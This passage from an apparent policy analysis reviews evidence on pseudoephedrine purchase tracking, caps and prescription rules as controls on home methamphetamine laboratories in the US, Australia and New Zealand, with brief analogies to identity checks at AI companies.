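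### Smaller batches and better detection

One possible explanation for the rise is that a simpler production method spread from 2007. It made less of the drug per batch and needed less medicine, so more users could make their own supply. Among laboratories that police seized from 2008 to 2011 and recorded a capacity for, more than 87% could make less than two ounces. In the model from the first section, this reduces the quantity a misuser needs. A misuser who needs less than the monthly cap can buy it all under one identity, and a stop-sale system won't block the purchases.

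The new method appeared in both tracking and non-tracking states, which fits the pattern in the table. It also inflates the count of lab incidents, because that count ignores how much each laboratory makes. GAO's figures therefore don't rule out that tracking reduced methamphetamine production while the number of laboratories grew.

The Tan Sheet's *Rx-Only Pseudoephedrine Stalls As Meth Solution In Tennessee, Indiana* reports that the manufacturers' association had a different explanation for a rise in Tennessee: tracking had helped police find existing laboratories. This is partly plausible, since investigators did follow purchase alerts to people who made the drug. The timing in Kentucky also fits, because incidents climbed as soon as tracking began.

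Better detection through tracking may have added to the totals in some states, but it cannot explain most of the increase. Oklahoma's incidents kept falling in the first year after tracking began, then jumped from 194 in 2008 to 784 in 2009, with no new tracking system to account for the jump. Michigan's incidents quadrupled without statewide tracking.

### Smurfing and the price of another identity

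Officials also blamed smurfing for the rise. In small operations, users asked relatives and friends to buy medicine for them. Larger groups sold what they collected to brokers, who often sold it on to Mexican trafficking organisations with very large laboratories in California. The recruited buyers included elderly and homeless people, students, people with mental disabilities and gang members.

Smurfs resold boxes that cost $7 or less in a pharmacy for $30 to $100, a markup of at least $23 to $93. That markup is roughly what the cap cost a maker who needed more medicine than one identity could buy. The average box sold through the exchange in 2011 held just under 2 grams and the largest held 3.6, so the markup on one identity's monthly 9 grams was about $60 to $430, depending on box size.

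The invented example in the first section used a cost of $80 per identity, near the bottom of this range. At the real prices, the 90 grams in that example would have cost between about $600 and $4,300 more than the shelf price. These figures probably overstate what a typical maker paid, because they include brokers' profits and leave out makers whose relatives bought the medicine for them without charging a fee. They also reflect barriers to bulk buying besides the cap, such as shops' own limits and the risk of arrest.

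The markup shows the rules made the medicine much more expensive for illegal buyers. Some methamphetamine makers presumably gave up, though nobody has counted them. The drug was worth the extra cost to those who kept paying, and their purchases spread over more identities.

False IDs allowed a small group to do the same without recruiting anyone. Police discovered the Tennessee ring mentioned in the first section through a routine traffic stop. At least eight people with more than 70 false identities had obtained over 664 grams in nine months. The exchange had blocked only one of their purchases, for 2.4 grams. That was about 0.4% of the grams the ring tried to buy, compared with about 3.5% for all customers in Tennessee in the first ten months of that year.

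Eight people buying 9 grams a month under their own names would have reached 648 grams in nine months without exceeding the cap. A group of this size could therefore have collected nearly as much with genuine IDs, and even a perfect identity check would not have prevented that. Their purchases would still have been criminal, because buying medicine for a methamphetamine laboratory is illegal even within the cap.

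The false identities still helped the ring by keeping the members' real names out of the records, where an alert or a later search might have exposed them. The 664 grams is also a minimum, and the members may have bought more under their own names. A stronger identity check would have made the ring easier to trace, even if it barely reduced how much eight people could buy.

### Refusing the sale or letting police see it

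Buying more than the cap allows is an offence. Under their earlier lead-generating systems, police in Indiana and Tennessee had used such purchases to make arrests or to obtain warrants to search homes they suspected contained laboratories. After both states moved to NPLEx, the exchange blocked these purchases, so police lost the grounds for a warrant. Officers told GAO that investigations became slower and needed more staff. Tennessee's methamphetamine task force reported in June 2013 that the number of suspicious sales it identified had fallen by 18%, and it began looking for other signs of diversion. Both states kept running their own databases alongside the exchange.

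In the earlier example, the misuser needs ten identities and must spend $800 in total to buy 90 grams under a stop-sale system. Under a lead-generating system, the same person could buy all 90 grams with one identity for $30 plus the risk of a $5,000 penalty. The expected cost is below $800 unless police catch and punish more than about 15% of such buyers, so the stop-sale system deters more if police act on few of the leads.

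Even if police act on every lead, a careful misuser can still split the purchases among ten identities for $800, just as under a stop-sale system. The lead-generating system is more useful against careless buyers, who reveal themselves and may lead police to a laboratory. Tennessee used a lead-generating system until the end of 2011, and its 3.6-fold increase in incidents between 2007 and 2010 suggests that this was not enough. Because Tennessee had no stop-sale system in those years, the increase there, unlike the results from the other two states in the audit, is not evidence about whether refusing sales works.

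The change of system in January 2012 offers a better test. The state counted 1,687 incidents in 2011 and 1,811 in 2012, a rise of 7%, and Mattson concludes that incidents did not fall substantially under NPLEx. But police had searched less actively for laboratories from March to June 2011, when federal money for cleanup ran out. With those four months excluded from both years, incidents fell by 11%, from 1,362 to 1,217.

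The exchange may have contributed to this modest fall, though a comparison of two years in one state cannot rule out other causes. Estimated sales of the medicine fell by about 2% in the first year, so the new system removed little of the supply. Incidents dropped from 183 a month in early 2013 to 114 a month from June to October. The task force linked that drop to local prescription rules, pharmacists who limited sales, and federal prosecutions, and thought that police might also have had less money for searches.

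### County sales and tighter caps

If much of the medicine sold within the cap still reached methamphetamine laboratories, places with higher sales should have had more laboratories. Researchers at the University of Kentucky tested this with 2010 data from the state's tracking system. According to *UK Study Links Pseudoephedrine Sales and Methamphetamine Production* (2012), sales per resident varied 565-fold between counties, and counties with higher sales had more laboratories. Each additional 13 grams sold per 100 residents was associated with one more laboratory in the county.

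Colds and allergies cannot plausibly account for a 565-fold difference. Shopping patterns may account for some of it, since a county with large pharmacies draws customers from neighbouring counties that have few. The study cannot show whether plentiful medicine encouraged people to set up laboratories or whether people already running laboratories drove up local sales. Either way, the result contradicts the manufacturers' association, which told Tennessee's analysts that sales had little correlation with the number of laboratories.

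The association also argued that smurfing could not be common in Tennessee because the number of separate buyers had fallen by 5% in a year. This is weak evidence, because a few thousand smurfs would barely change the total of 460,422 people who bought the medicine in the first half of 2013. Four in five of those people bought less than 5 grams in six months, although the cap allowed 54 grams. Only 2,576 bought 30 grams or more, and by a rough calculation they accounted for 4% to 7% of all the grams sold. A much tighter cap would therefore have affected few honest customers.

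Several states capped how much pseudoephedrine a person could buy in a year. Kentucky set its limit at 24 grams from July 2012, while the federal monthly cap allows 108 grams over a year. A methamphetamine maker therefore needed 4.5 times as many identities to buy the same amount over a year. Sales per resident fell by 35%, and lab incidents fell by 52% between 2012 and 2013, compared with 7% in the rest of the country. After Tennessee set a limit of 28.8 grams in 2014, sales fell by 30%. Lab incidents there fell by 43%, compared with 19% elsewhere. Tracking probably helped most by making these annual caps enforceable.

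Freeman and colleagues conclude that incidents fell furthest in the states with the strictest annual limits, but their figures don't fit this pattern neatly. Between 2012 and 2013, incidents also fell by 43% in Oklahoma and 49% in West Virginia, where the annual limits were 60 and 48 grams. Other measures also overlapped with the limits. Kentucky had recently begun barring convicted methamphetamine offenders from buying the medicine, and some pharmacies in Tennessee and West Virginia had switched to versions that are harder to convert into methamphetamine. The stricter limits probably reduced the number of laboratories, but by how much is uncertain.

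Arkansas had tracked sales since 2006, but incidents kept rising, reaching 824 in 2010. In 2011 the state added vetting. Pharmacists had to decide whether each buyer had a legitimate medical need, and anyone without an Arkansas or active-duty military ID needed a prescription. Incidents fell to 104 in 2012 and 43 in 2014. Purchases fell by 88% between 2009 and 2014, far more than under the annual caps. Some large chains stopped selling the medicine without a prescription, so much of the burden must have fallen on people with ordinary colds.

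### Cheaper imports and the decline of home laboratories

Home production has since almost disappeared. DEA (2024) reports that laboratory seizures fell from 23,700 in 2004 to 60 in 2023. FOX 17, a Michigan television station, reports that the agency's figure for 2019 was 890. The Office of National Drug Control Policy's *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas 2023 Efforts to Stop Methamphetamine Trafficking* reports a separate count of seizures by federally funded drug task forces, which fell from 5,000 in 2012 to 34 in 2023.

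In its *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment*, the DEA credited the federal law of 2006 with reducing domestic production, and added that home producers could not compete with cheaper methamphetamine from elsewhere. The law alone cannot explain the later collapse, because it was in force throughout the rise of 2007 to 2010. Cheap imports explain it better. In the model's terms, the other supplier had probably become cheaper than the logged route.

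Nearly all the methamphetamine sold in the United States now comes from Mexico. Samples that DEA laboratories tested in 2023 averaged 94.9% purity, compared with 56.6% in the data Dobkin's team used for the period before the state laws. The two sets of samples may not be fully comparable. Task forces seized nearly 115 metric tons of the drug in 2023. NPLEx handles more than 120,000 transactions a day, or about 44 million a year. Some laboratories might reopen if states stopped tracking sales, but most users have little reason to make their own methamphetamine when the imported drug is purer and cheaper.

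## Real-time tracking of cold medicine sales in Australia

Project STOP, Australia's counterpart to NPLEx, combines an identity check with a shared record of customers' recent purchases. Pharmacists use it to vet each customer and decide whether to sell, whereas NPLEx applies a fixed cap. GuildLink, a subsidiary of the Pharmacy Guild of Australia, developed the database with the Queensland police, and pharmacies in that state began using it in November 2005.

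### How a pharmacist checks a request

The pharmacist asks why the customer needs the medicine, then enters the product, the number on the customer's photo ID and usually the customer's name. The database searches for other recent requests under the same ID. Jason Ferris, a researcher who has studied the system, told the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the supply and use of methamphetamines, particularly ice, in Victoria* (2014) that the search covers the previous 24 or 48 hours, depending on the state. If the search finds a match, the pharmacist sees the customer's history for at least the past 100 days.

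The pharmacist can then allow the sale, refuse it or record a "safety sale". *Assessing the utility of Project STOP in reducing pseudoephedrine diversion* (Ferris, Devaney and colleagues, 2016) explains that a safety sale is for pharmacists who doubt the request but are uncomfortable confronting the customer. They sell the medicine but record their doubt. Police can also search the database, and each state's police set their own threshold for flagging a buyer.

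Project STOP became available in other states from 2007 as a voluntary tool. Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* that by 2016 real-time recording was compulsory in Queensland, South Australia, Western Australia and the two mainland territories, but still voluntary in New South Wales, Victoria and Tasmania. The Pharmacy Guild told the Parliament of Victoria that its members spend about A$1 million a year on a system that reduces their own sales.

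National rules also changed in 2006. Packets containing more than 720 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, a fifth of the American daily cap, became prescription-only, and pharmacists had to be directly involved in selling smaller ones. These changes came within months of Project STOP's launch, so their effects are hard to separate from those of Project STOP.

### Laboratories, police incidents and treatment in Queensland

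Ferris and colleagues examined the laboratories that Queensland police detected each month from January 2004 to December 2013. They used joinpoint regression, a method that finds the months in which a trend changes. Detections fell by 1.13% a month until July 2008, rose by 8.62% a month until August 2009, and then stayed roughly level. Compounded, the first trend is a fall of about 46% over four and a half years, and the second nearly triples detections in 13 months. (The 2025 systematic review lists these figures as rates per 100,000 people, but they are monthly percentage changes.)

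Project STOP explains little of the fall in detections, which began 22 months before the system did and did not speed up when it arrived. The later rise is just as hard to attribute to it. Detections began climbing a month after 90% of pharmacies had joined, but in 2008 the police also trained more officers to recognise laboratories and gave regional intelligence staff access to the database. New controls on equipment that year led makers to use smaller, improvised laboratories, which can raise the number detected without raising output. Ferris and colleagues suggest that makers may also have used medicine brought in from outside Queensland or production methods that do not need pseudoephedrine. Their study had no comparison state, so it cannot show how much each factor contributed.

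In *Pharmaceutical sales of pseudoephedrine*, Mazerolle, McGuffog and colleagues (2017) tested whether monthly police incidents in Queensland changed after November 2005, using a longer series that ran from 1996 to 2011.

| Type of incident | Number, 1996–2011 | Change after Project STOP began |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 5,938 | Fall, not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15) |
| Supply and trafficking | 20,094 | Significant rise (*p* = 0.0001) |
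| Possession or use | 118,926 | No significant change (*p* = 0.59) |

The paper concludes that electronic tracking can reduce people's capacity to make methamphetamine, but a non-significant fall can't support that conclusion. The rise in supply incidents could mean more trafficking, perhaps to replace local production, or more successful policing. In November 2006 the Queensland Government (2006) credited the database's pharmacy sales records with 36 arrests and 195 charges, and said that police had closed seven laboratories.

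Treatment figures raise the same difficulty. In a 2012 doctoral thesis, Ingrid McGuffog analysed monthly admissions for methamphetamine treatment in Queensland. Giommoni and colleagues report that she found about 33 extra admissions in the month after Project STOP began and another 32 in June 2008, when they say recording became compulsory. Admissions declined for 29 months after the January 2006 regulations, and the national rollout in 2007 made no difference. Alcohol and cannabis admissions did not change at any of these points, so a general expansion of treatment is unlikely to explain the increases.

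Ferris gave the Victorian inquiry a better explanation for the rise in admissions than more drug use, or users seeking help because the drug had become scarce. McGuffog had separated people whom the police sent to treatment from those who came by themselves. After Project STOP began, police referrals rose sharply and voluntary admissions fell, possibly because the referrals took places that volunteers would have filled. If so, the rise in admissions reflects what police did with their new information and is weak evidence of how much methamphetamine people were using.

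The date of the second rise is also uncertain. Ferris told the inquiry he believed recording became compulsory in 2007, but the title of a guidance document from the state health department, the Guild and the police refers to changes that became mandatory on 1 July 2010.

### Frequent buyers

The sales records measure repeat buying more directly. Ferris and colleagues estimated that an adult with several colds a year needs about ten packets, and treated anyone with 21 or more transactions a year as a suspected "pseudo-runner", the Australian term for a smurf. Queensland had 54 such buyers in 2006, 648 in 2010 and 461 in 2013. The early growth partly reflects pharmacies joining the system, but nearly all had joined by 2010, so the later 29% fall is probably real, at least in the number of identities recorded.

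These buyers made up about 0.1% of customers and, by a rough calculation from the published table, 2.5% of transactions. The typical buyer made 26 transactions a year, which at one packet each is about 19 grams, below even Kentucky's annual cap of 24 grams. A system that only enforced the American caps would have treated most of them as ordinary customers.

They also visited fewer pharmacies. The highest number that any one of them used in a year fell from 132 in 2007 to 19 in 2013, and the median fell from 10.5 in 2006 to three. Buying from dozens of pharmacies under one name had evidently become unattractive. Those who remained may have included people with chronic sinus trouble whom the pharmacist knew and people who had found a lenient pharmacist. A shared record does little if pharmacists don't act on it, and Ferris told the Parliament of Victoria that some pharmacies had sold to the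 same person more than 20 times in a year.

Police monitoring was also incomplete. The police threshold flagged 1,289 people over eight years, while the annual counts of suspected pseudo-runners add up to 3,149. Ferris and colleagues concluded that this single threshold missed active pseudo-runners and recommended better ways to identify them.

### Refused sales in Western Australia

Project STOP was voluntary for Western Australian pharmacies from April 2007 and compulsory from November 2010. Hattingh and colleagues analysed 2.57 million requests from 572 pharmacies between December 2007 and February 2014. They adjusted for seasons and population growth, and tested for a sudden jump when recording became compulsory and for a change in the yearly trend. Pharmacists refused 0.9% of all requests and recorded another 2.2% as safety sales.

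| Outcome per pharmacy, adjusted for population | Yearly trend before | Jump in November 2010 | Yearly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | −3%, not significant | None | −7% |
| Refused requests | +14% | +17% | −20% |

The fall in total requests may be smaller than it looks. The number of pharmacies in the system grew from 523 in 2011 to 564 in 2013, about 4% a year. When more pharmacies share the same customers, each receives fewer requests, so this growth could account for roughly half of the 7% fall, but it cannot explain the much steeper fall in refusals.

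The jump in refusals fits the explanation by Hattingh's team that pharmacies which had stayed outside the system began refusing people they would previously have served. The team suggests that the later fall happened because illicit buyers learned about the tracking and feared being caught. It also mentions that customers may have switched to medicines containing phenylephrine, a substitute that studies have found less effective as a decongestant. Pharmacists had also become more cautious after the rule changes, which could explain lower sales, but more caution alone should have produced more refusals.

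Seasonal patterns suggest that the customers pharmacists refused differed from their usual customers. Requests were about two and a half times as high in winter as in summer, but refusals were only about 8% higher. Many of the refused customers therefore probably did not have colds, although some may have had allergies or chronic congestion.

Refused sales in Queensland followed a similar pattern. They rose until July 2010 and then fell by about 2% a month, a total drop of more than half by the end of 2013. Allowed sales stayed level.

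### What fewer refusals could mean

The number of refusals depends on how many people make improper requests and how often pharmacists recognise them, so refusals can fall whether misuse falls or rises. For example, pharmacists might receive 1,000 improper requests a year, refusing 200 and granting 800. If half the buyers give up, refusals fall to 100 and successful purchases to 400. If nobody gives up but pharmacists recognise only half as many improper requests, refusals also fall to 100, but successful purchases rise to 900.

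Other data could separate the possible causes.

| Possible cause of fewer refusals | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| Buyers give up | Police find fewer pharmacy packets in laboratories, and other supply does not grow |
| Buyers use more identities | Buyers with short histories multiply, and more IDs fail a check against official registers |
| Pharmacists become less careful | Researchers posing as suspicious customers get the medicine more often |
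| Pharmacies leave sales unrecorded | Wholesale deliveries exceed recorded sales |
| Buyers go to another state | Sales rise in nearby places with weaker rules |
| Customers switch to a substitute medicine | Sales of phenylephrine products rise as pseudoephedrine sales fall |

Queensland's records allow a partial test of the second explanation. The number of people with only one transaction in the year fell by 11% between 2010 and 2013, so there was no large rise in new identities. But the 187 frequent buyers who disappeared over that period would have made only about 5,400 purchases a year. If they had used a new identity for each purchase, they would have added only roughly 2% to the number of one-time buyers, and a mild winter could easily reduce sales enough to hide that. Ferris told the Victorian inquiry that fewer high-volume buyers could mean either that police had caught them or that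 they had found ways around the system, including false IDs.

In *Disrupting domestic 'ice' production*, Webster, Mazerolle and colleagues (2017) surveyed 620 pharmacists in two jurisdictions and concluded that the partnership between pharmacies and police was crucial to deterring pseudo-runners. Pharmacists can see that a suspicious customer has stopped coming, but they seldom learn whether that person has quit or gone elsewhere.

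### Pharmacies and states outside the system

Project STOP was voluntary in Victoria, where Ferris estimated that 60% to 70% of pharmacies used it, though not necessarily for every sale. Victoria recorded about 250,000 transactions a year for 5.7 million people, while Queensland recorded half a million for 4.6 million. Victoria's rate per head was 40% of Queensland's. If people in both states bought similar amounts, the voluntary system missed most sales in Victoria.

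Two purchases can be linked only if both are recorded, so the share of pairs lost is larger than the share of sales missing. If pharmacists record 40% of sales at random, they can link only 16% of pairs (0.4 × 0.4). If they record 95%, they can link 90%. They can link even fewer when buyers seek out pharmacies that do not take part. In Victoria about one recorded buyer in 1,000 exceeded the threshold for a suspected pseudo-runner, the same share as in Queensland. Because so many purchases in Victoria went unrecorded, the true share there may well have been higher.

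State borders have the same effect on a larger scale. Ferris and colleagues think it highly likely that people were bringing medicine into Queensland while only that state had the system. *Reducing the methamphetamine problem in Australia* (Ransley, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2011) reports that drug squad officers in Queensland, Victoria and Tasmania expected Project STOP to work better where recording was compulsory, though nobody had yet compared the results of compulsory and voluntary recording.

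### Agreement with the American results

In both Australia and the United States, no fall in laboratory detections clearly followed the start of tracking, and detections later rose as small-scale production spread. Tracking might have been expected to work better in Australia, where law enforcement agencies estimated in 2009 that 90% of the pseudoephedrine in illegal laboratories came from pharmacies. Most American methamphetamine came from large producers who did not depend on pharmacies.

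Giommoni and colleagues see a difference only in treatment admissions, and suggest that small laboratories played a different role in Australia. Police referrals could explain the increases in admissions equally well. The reviewers judged only one of the five Australian measures effective, apparently the January 2006 regulations.

Use did not fall much either. In national surveys that Hattingh's team cites, 2.3% of Australians aged 14 and over had recently used methamphetamine or amphetamine in 2007, and 2.1% in both 2010 and 2013. By 2013 more of the users were taking it daily or weekly, and more were taking the stronger crystal form.

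Imports make the comparison even closer. Ann Roche, in *Commentary on Mazerolle et al. (2017)*, reports that the vast majority of Australia's crystal methamphetamine was coming from overseas, and that border detections rose by 47% in the year to 2014–15. Roche asks whether tracking had encouraged the shift to imports. The Australian Crime Commission gave some support to this idea in 2015, when it suggested that growing detections of pseudoephedrine at the border might reflect the difficulty of getting it domestically after Project STOP.

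The timing fits less well. The Commission had reported in 2014 that methamphetamine imports were growing without a fall in domestic production, so imports seem at first to have added to local supply. The number of laboratories nationally fell later, from 757 in 2012–13 to 432 in 2017–18, according to figures from Ferris and colleagues and UNSW's *Australian Illicit Drug Policy Timeline* (2021). The Examiner's *Queensland clan labs disappearing as imported drugs flooded in* reports that the state's crime commission described a sharp swing from domestic production to imports. The Queensland commission pointed to high demand and the huge profits that drew interstate and international crime groups to the state, which would have attracted importers even without the pharmacy database.

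## Prescription-only rules in Oregon and Mississippi

Oregon made medicines containing pseudoephedrine prescription-only in July 2006, and Mississippi followed in July 2010. Under Project STOP, a pharmacist decides at the counter whether to sell the medicine, whereas under a prescription rule, a doctor or other prescriber first judges whether the patient needs it. Pharmacies can still keep a record. Mississippi pharmacies reported prescriptions to a state database, though Oregon had no such database until 2011.

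### How vetting raises the cost of another buyer

Under a prescription rule, each buyer an organiser recruits has to convince a prescriber, and some will fail. Similarly, a customer seeking trusted access to an AI model has to give the company an acceptable reason.

Suppose that seeing a prescriber costs *d* and that a recruit succeeds with probability *a*. The organiser then pays for 1/*a* recruits, on average, to get one prescription, and the cost of the logged route from the first section becomes

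*L* = *n*[(*c* + *d*)/*a* + *pF*].

In the earlier invented example, ten identities cost $30 each plus an expected penalty of $50 each, or $800 in total. If a visit costs $50 and half the recruits succeed, the total rises to $2,100. A misuser who values the result at $900 would pay $800 but not $2,100.

A prescription can also help a misuser, because the prescriber sets the quantity and one convincing patient might get more than a cap would allow. If the next state still sells the medicine without a prescription, using the ten buyers there costs $800 plus travel, so the misuse continues as long as the trip costs less than $100.

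### Why two studies of Oregon disagree

Officials gave the prescription rule much of the credit for the near disappearance of Oregon's laboratories. GAO supported them, estimating with a statistical model that the rule reduced lab incidents by 97%. But Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues (2012), in *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products to prescription only*, found no significant effect. Yearly counts from the GAO audit show why the choice of method matters.

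| Year | Incidents in Oregon | Incidents in Washington, which had no prescription rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 632 | 962 |
| 2005 | 232 | 547 |
| 2006 | 67 | 337 |
| 2007 | 43 | 240 |
| 2008 | 48 | 127 |
| 2009 | 17 | 70 |
| 2010 | 21 | 46 |

GAO applied difference-in-differences to average yearly rates and adjusted for factors such as police numbers and distance from Mexico. Oregon's average before the prescription rule included years with about 600 incidents, but the steepest fall came in 2005, when the state moved the medicine behind the counter. Comparison with other states could correct for this only if their incidents had fallen as steeply and stayed low. In much of the country incidents rebounded after 2007, and GAO's method counted the resulting difference from Oregon as part of the rule's effect.

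James Cunningham's team used a time-series method to test whether monthly counts of laboratory seizures shifted at the date of the rule. Seizures in Oregon and nearby states had largely bottomed out months before the rule and changed little after it. The researchers call this a floor effect, meaning too few laboratories remained for the rule to make a sizable difference.

GAO acknowledged that Oregon's rate was already falling and fairly low. It attributed the disagreement to the different methods and to its more recent data, since the DEA's intelligence centre had added more than 30,000 incidents to the national database during 2012. In the updated counts, most of the fall still happened before July 2006.

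The timing favours Cunningham's reading. Between 2006 and 2010, incidents fell by 69% in Oregon and by 86% in Washington. The prescription rule may have helped Oregon prevent the rebound that other regions saw, but Washington, Idaho and Nevada avoided a rebound without such a rule.

### A larger effect in Mississippi

Mississippi is a better test because police there were still finding many laboratories (960 incidents in 2009). James Cunningham's team estimated that the prescription-only rule reduced seizures by 28.9 a month, or 50.2%, while nearby states had no comparable decline. The data ended in early 2011, so the shortage of cleanup money that began that February is unlikely to explain the result.

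A second study, led by a different Cunningham, found a larger effect. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production...*, used synthetic control, which compares Mississippi with a weighted average of other states. An algorithm chooses the weights so that the average resembles Mississippi before the law changed. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect of the law.

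Synthetic Mississippi was 29% Tennessee, 27% the District of Columbia, 24% Missouri and 20% Kentucky, with a very small share of Alaska. In the three months before the state enacted the law, police seized an average of 78.7 small laboratories a month in the real Mississippi, compared with 78.5 in the synthetic one. Over the following two years, police seized 766 in the real state, 77% fewer than the 3,403 in the synthetic one. The researchers repeated the analysis for 48 other states and the District of Columbia, none of which had introduced such a rule in that period. None showed as large a fall, so the chance of Mississippi ranking first by luck was about one in 50.

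The two estimates differ partly because they measure the fall from different levels. The 50% is a drop from Mississippi's own earlier level, while the 77% is the gap below a synthetic state where seizures kept rising. Incidents rose until 2011 in Tennessee, Missouri and Kentucky, which made up most of the synthetic state, but they might not have done so in Mississippi without the rule. In Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana, incidents fell by 54% to 57% between 2009 and 2011, compared with 67% in Mississippi, but Alabama and Arkansas had also tightened their controls in 2011, so they are imperfect comparisons too. The rule probably had a large effect, but 77% may be too high.

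Local rules in Missouri provide some further support. In the southeast of the state, where most of the communities with prescription ordinances were, incidents fell by nearly half between 2010 and 2011, according to GAO. Statewide, they rose by nearly 7%. Cleanup money ran out both in the southeast and statewide, so the shortage alone cannot easily explain the difference.

Vetting could also succeed without a doctor. In Arkansas, where pharmacists judged the customer's need, incidents fell by 87% between 2010 and 2012, compared with 74% in Mississippi. States that relied on recording and the federal cap had no such clear success.

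### What an unchanged price implies about supply

Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker applied the same method to the price of methamphetamine and found no significant effect. They had expected any real shortage to raise the price noticeably, because earlier work by two of them had found that users buy only slightly less when the price rises. If, hypothetically, a 10% price rise made people buy 3% less, and a rule removed 9% of the supply that nobody replaced, the price would have to rise by about 30% for demand to fall to match.

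An unchanged price therefore suggests that the closed laboratories had supplied little of the market or that other suppliers quickly replaced their output. Both are plausible because the laboratories in the study made at most 200 doses per batch and Mexican imports dominated the market.

The price evidence is limited. Traffickers can move methamphetamine cheaply between states, so a local shortage might barely affect Mississippi's price. People who made the drug only for themselves could also have stopped without changing the price. The researchers could not measure use directly because Mississippi's treatment records were incomplete for most of 2010 and the state did not submit hospital data to the national collection.

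In a 2015 report summarised by Freeman and colleagues, the consultancy Carnevale Associates called the link between the prescription rules and the fall in laboratories spurious, mainly because methamphetamine supply and use remained high. But laboratories can close while imports grow, so high supply and use do not show that the link is spurious. The closures still prevented harm. GAO reports that the number of children Mississippi recorded as endangered by drugs fell by 81% in the rule's first year, and that the cost of cleaning up laboratories fell from over $1 million in 2010 to less than $400,000 in 2011. Small laboratories cause only a small part of methamphetamine's damage, however. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker cite national estimates for 2005 of $29 million for cleanup and $32 million for injuries and deaths, compared with $23 billion for all methamphetamine abuse.

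### Purchases across state borders

Police in Oregon and Mississippi told GAO that they knew of no laboratory whose operator had got the medicine with a forged prescription, from a dishonest doctor or by visiting several doctors. Misusers could get it more easily in neighbouring states, so this does not prove that doctors are hard to fool. When Oregon police could trace the medicine found at a laboratory, it always came from a neighbouring state, usually Washington. Smurfing groups in Mississippi turned to pharmacies in Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee.

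Sales databases in adjoining states recorded more than 30,000 purchases of the medicine by customers with Oregon IDs between October 2011 and August 2012. Customers with Mississippi IDs made more than 172,000 purchases in the three neighbouring states that used NPLEx, from the date each state joined (the earliest in June 2010) to July 2012. For comparison, pharmacies in Mississippi filled about 188,000 prescriptions for the medicine in 2011. Many of the cross-border buyers probably just had colds, but officers in one Mississippi county believed a substantial share of the medicine went to laboratories.

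Identity checks offered a way to close the gap. Arkansas already required a prescription from most people without a local ID, and in 2012 Alabama began requiring a prescription from residents of prescription-only states. In effect, checking IDs let pharmacists in one state apply another state's vetting rule. A buyer with a false local ID could still avoid the requirement.

### The cost to patients and doctors

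Pseudoephedrine sales in Mississippi fell 74%, from about 749,000 packs or prescriptions in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. The figures for sales without a prescription exclude Walmart. Sales of phenylephrine, the unrestricted substitute, also fell slightly. GAO suggests that some of the lost pseudoephedrine sales had been going to methamphetamine laboratories. Patients may also have gone without a decongestant or avoided a substitute they thought ineffective, and some clearly shopped in other states.

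State pharmacy boards and patient groups reported few complaints, although nobody had surveyed patients after the rules began. Medical associations in both states saw no substantial increase in doctors' work. A 2011 study for the manufacturers' association reported that patients could get a prescription by telephone or fax, which may be one reason. People without insurance or a regular doctor probably faced a higher cost.

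Industry-funded studies predicted a heavier burden. One, by Alex Brill, estimated that a prescription rule would cost government, consumers and insurers an additional $59 million, and that states would lose over $200 million in tax revenue over ten years. Freeman and colleagues warn that Brill gave little evidence for these figures and that the manufacturers' association paid for the work. In their own survey of 243 Kentucky doctors, 41% supported a prescription rule and 40% opposed it. In another Kentucky survey, 56% of 431 pharmacists supported one.

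Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham (2015), in *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, asked 2,000 online workers to choose between cold medicines with different prices and restrictions. On average, respondents wanted a box to cost $14.17 less if it required a prescription and $9.68 less if it was kept behind the counter. Having to show ID made no significant difference to the price they wanted.

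Scaled up to national sales, these figures imply a yearly cost of $810 million for prescriptions and $550 million for sale behind the counter. Because federal law already keeps the medicine behind the counter, a prescription rule would add only the difference, about $260 million. This estimate is rough because the choices were hypothetical and respondents oddly preferred boxes with a purchase limit. An extra cost of $4.49 a box also seems too small to explain a 74% fall in sales. Either a prescription was a bigger obstacle in practice, or much of the lost sales had gone to laboratories and pharmacies in other states.

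### The return to sale without a prescription

Oregon and Mississippi both ended their prescription requirements on 1 January 2022. New Zealand, which had introduced one in 2011, followed in 2024.

| Place | Conditions of sale now |
|---|---|
| Oregon | Photo ID, minimum age of 18 and electronic tracking |
| Mississippi | Electronic tracking, with caps of 3.6 grams a day and 7.2 grams a month |
| New Zealand | Consultation with a pharmacist, who records the sale |

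The main argument for ending Oregon's prescription requirement was that methamphetamine production had moved from home laboratories to Mexico, according to the Hermiston Herald's *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House*. A Mississippi senator made a similar point about smuggled methamphetamine, and the Natchez Democrat's *Mississippi Capitol actions have real-life impact* also reports that some consumers had found other decongestants too weak. Mississippi's change was due to expire in 2024, but legislators made it permanent in March 2023 (LegiScan, *MS SB2282*, 2023).

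Home laboratories did not return in large numbers after both states relaxed their prescription rules. The DEA counted only 60 seizures nationwide in 2023, the second year after the change. The rules may still have been useful in 2010, before cheap imports displaced home production.

New Zealand's rule had a harsher effect on patients. According to the Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024), few people visit a doctor for a cold, so doctors rarely prescribed the medicine, manufacturers let their product approvals lapse, and the medicine became unavailable. The number of laboratories that police found generally fell after 2011, but frequent drug users reported that methamphetamine became easier to get and cheaper over the following years. The ministry concluded that suppliers had adapted by importing more of the finished drug. Medicine diverted within the country had been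 a modest source anyway, accounting for 10% or more of the methamphetamine supply according to a 2009 estimate.

Before the change, the ministry expected more small laboratories and a greater risk of pharmacy robberies, but little effect on the total supply of methamphetamine. It also warned that New Zealand had no electronic system for tracking purchases across pharmacies, so police would struggle to spot people who bought from several. The authorities were already seizing more pseudoephedrine tablets in 2023, so any test of the ministry's forecast will need to allow for that earlier trend.

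Pseudoephedrine returned to New Zealand pharmacies in May 2024. According to News Wire's *Pseudoephedrine could go back on open pharmacy shelves* (2026), the manufacturer Reckitt Benckiser has since asked the country's medicines regulator to let shoppers take packs from the shelf themselves if they contain no more than one day's dose. A committee was due to consider the request on 28 October 2026.

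## Identity checks and request logs at AI companies

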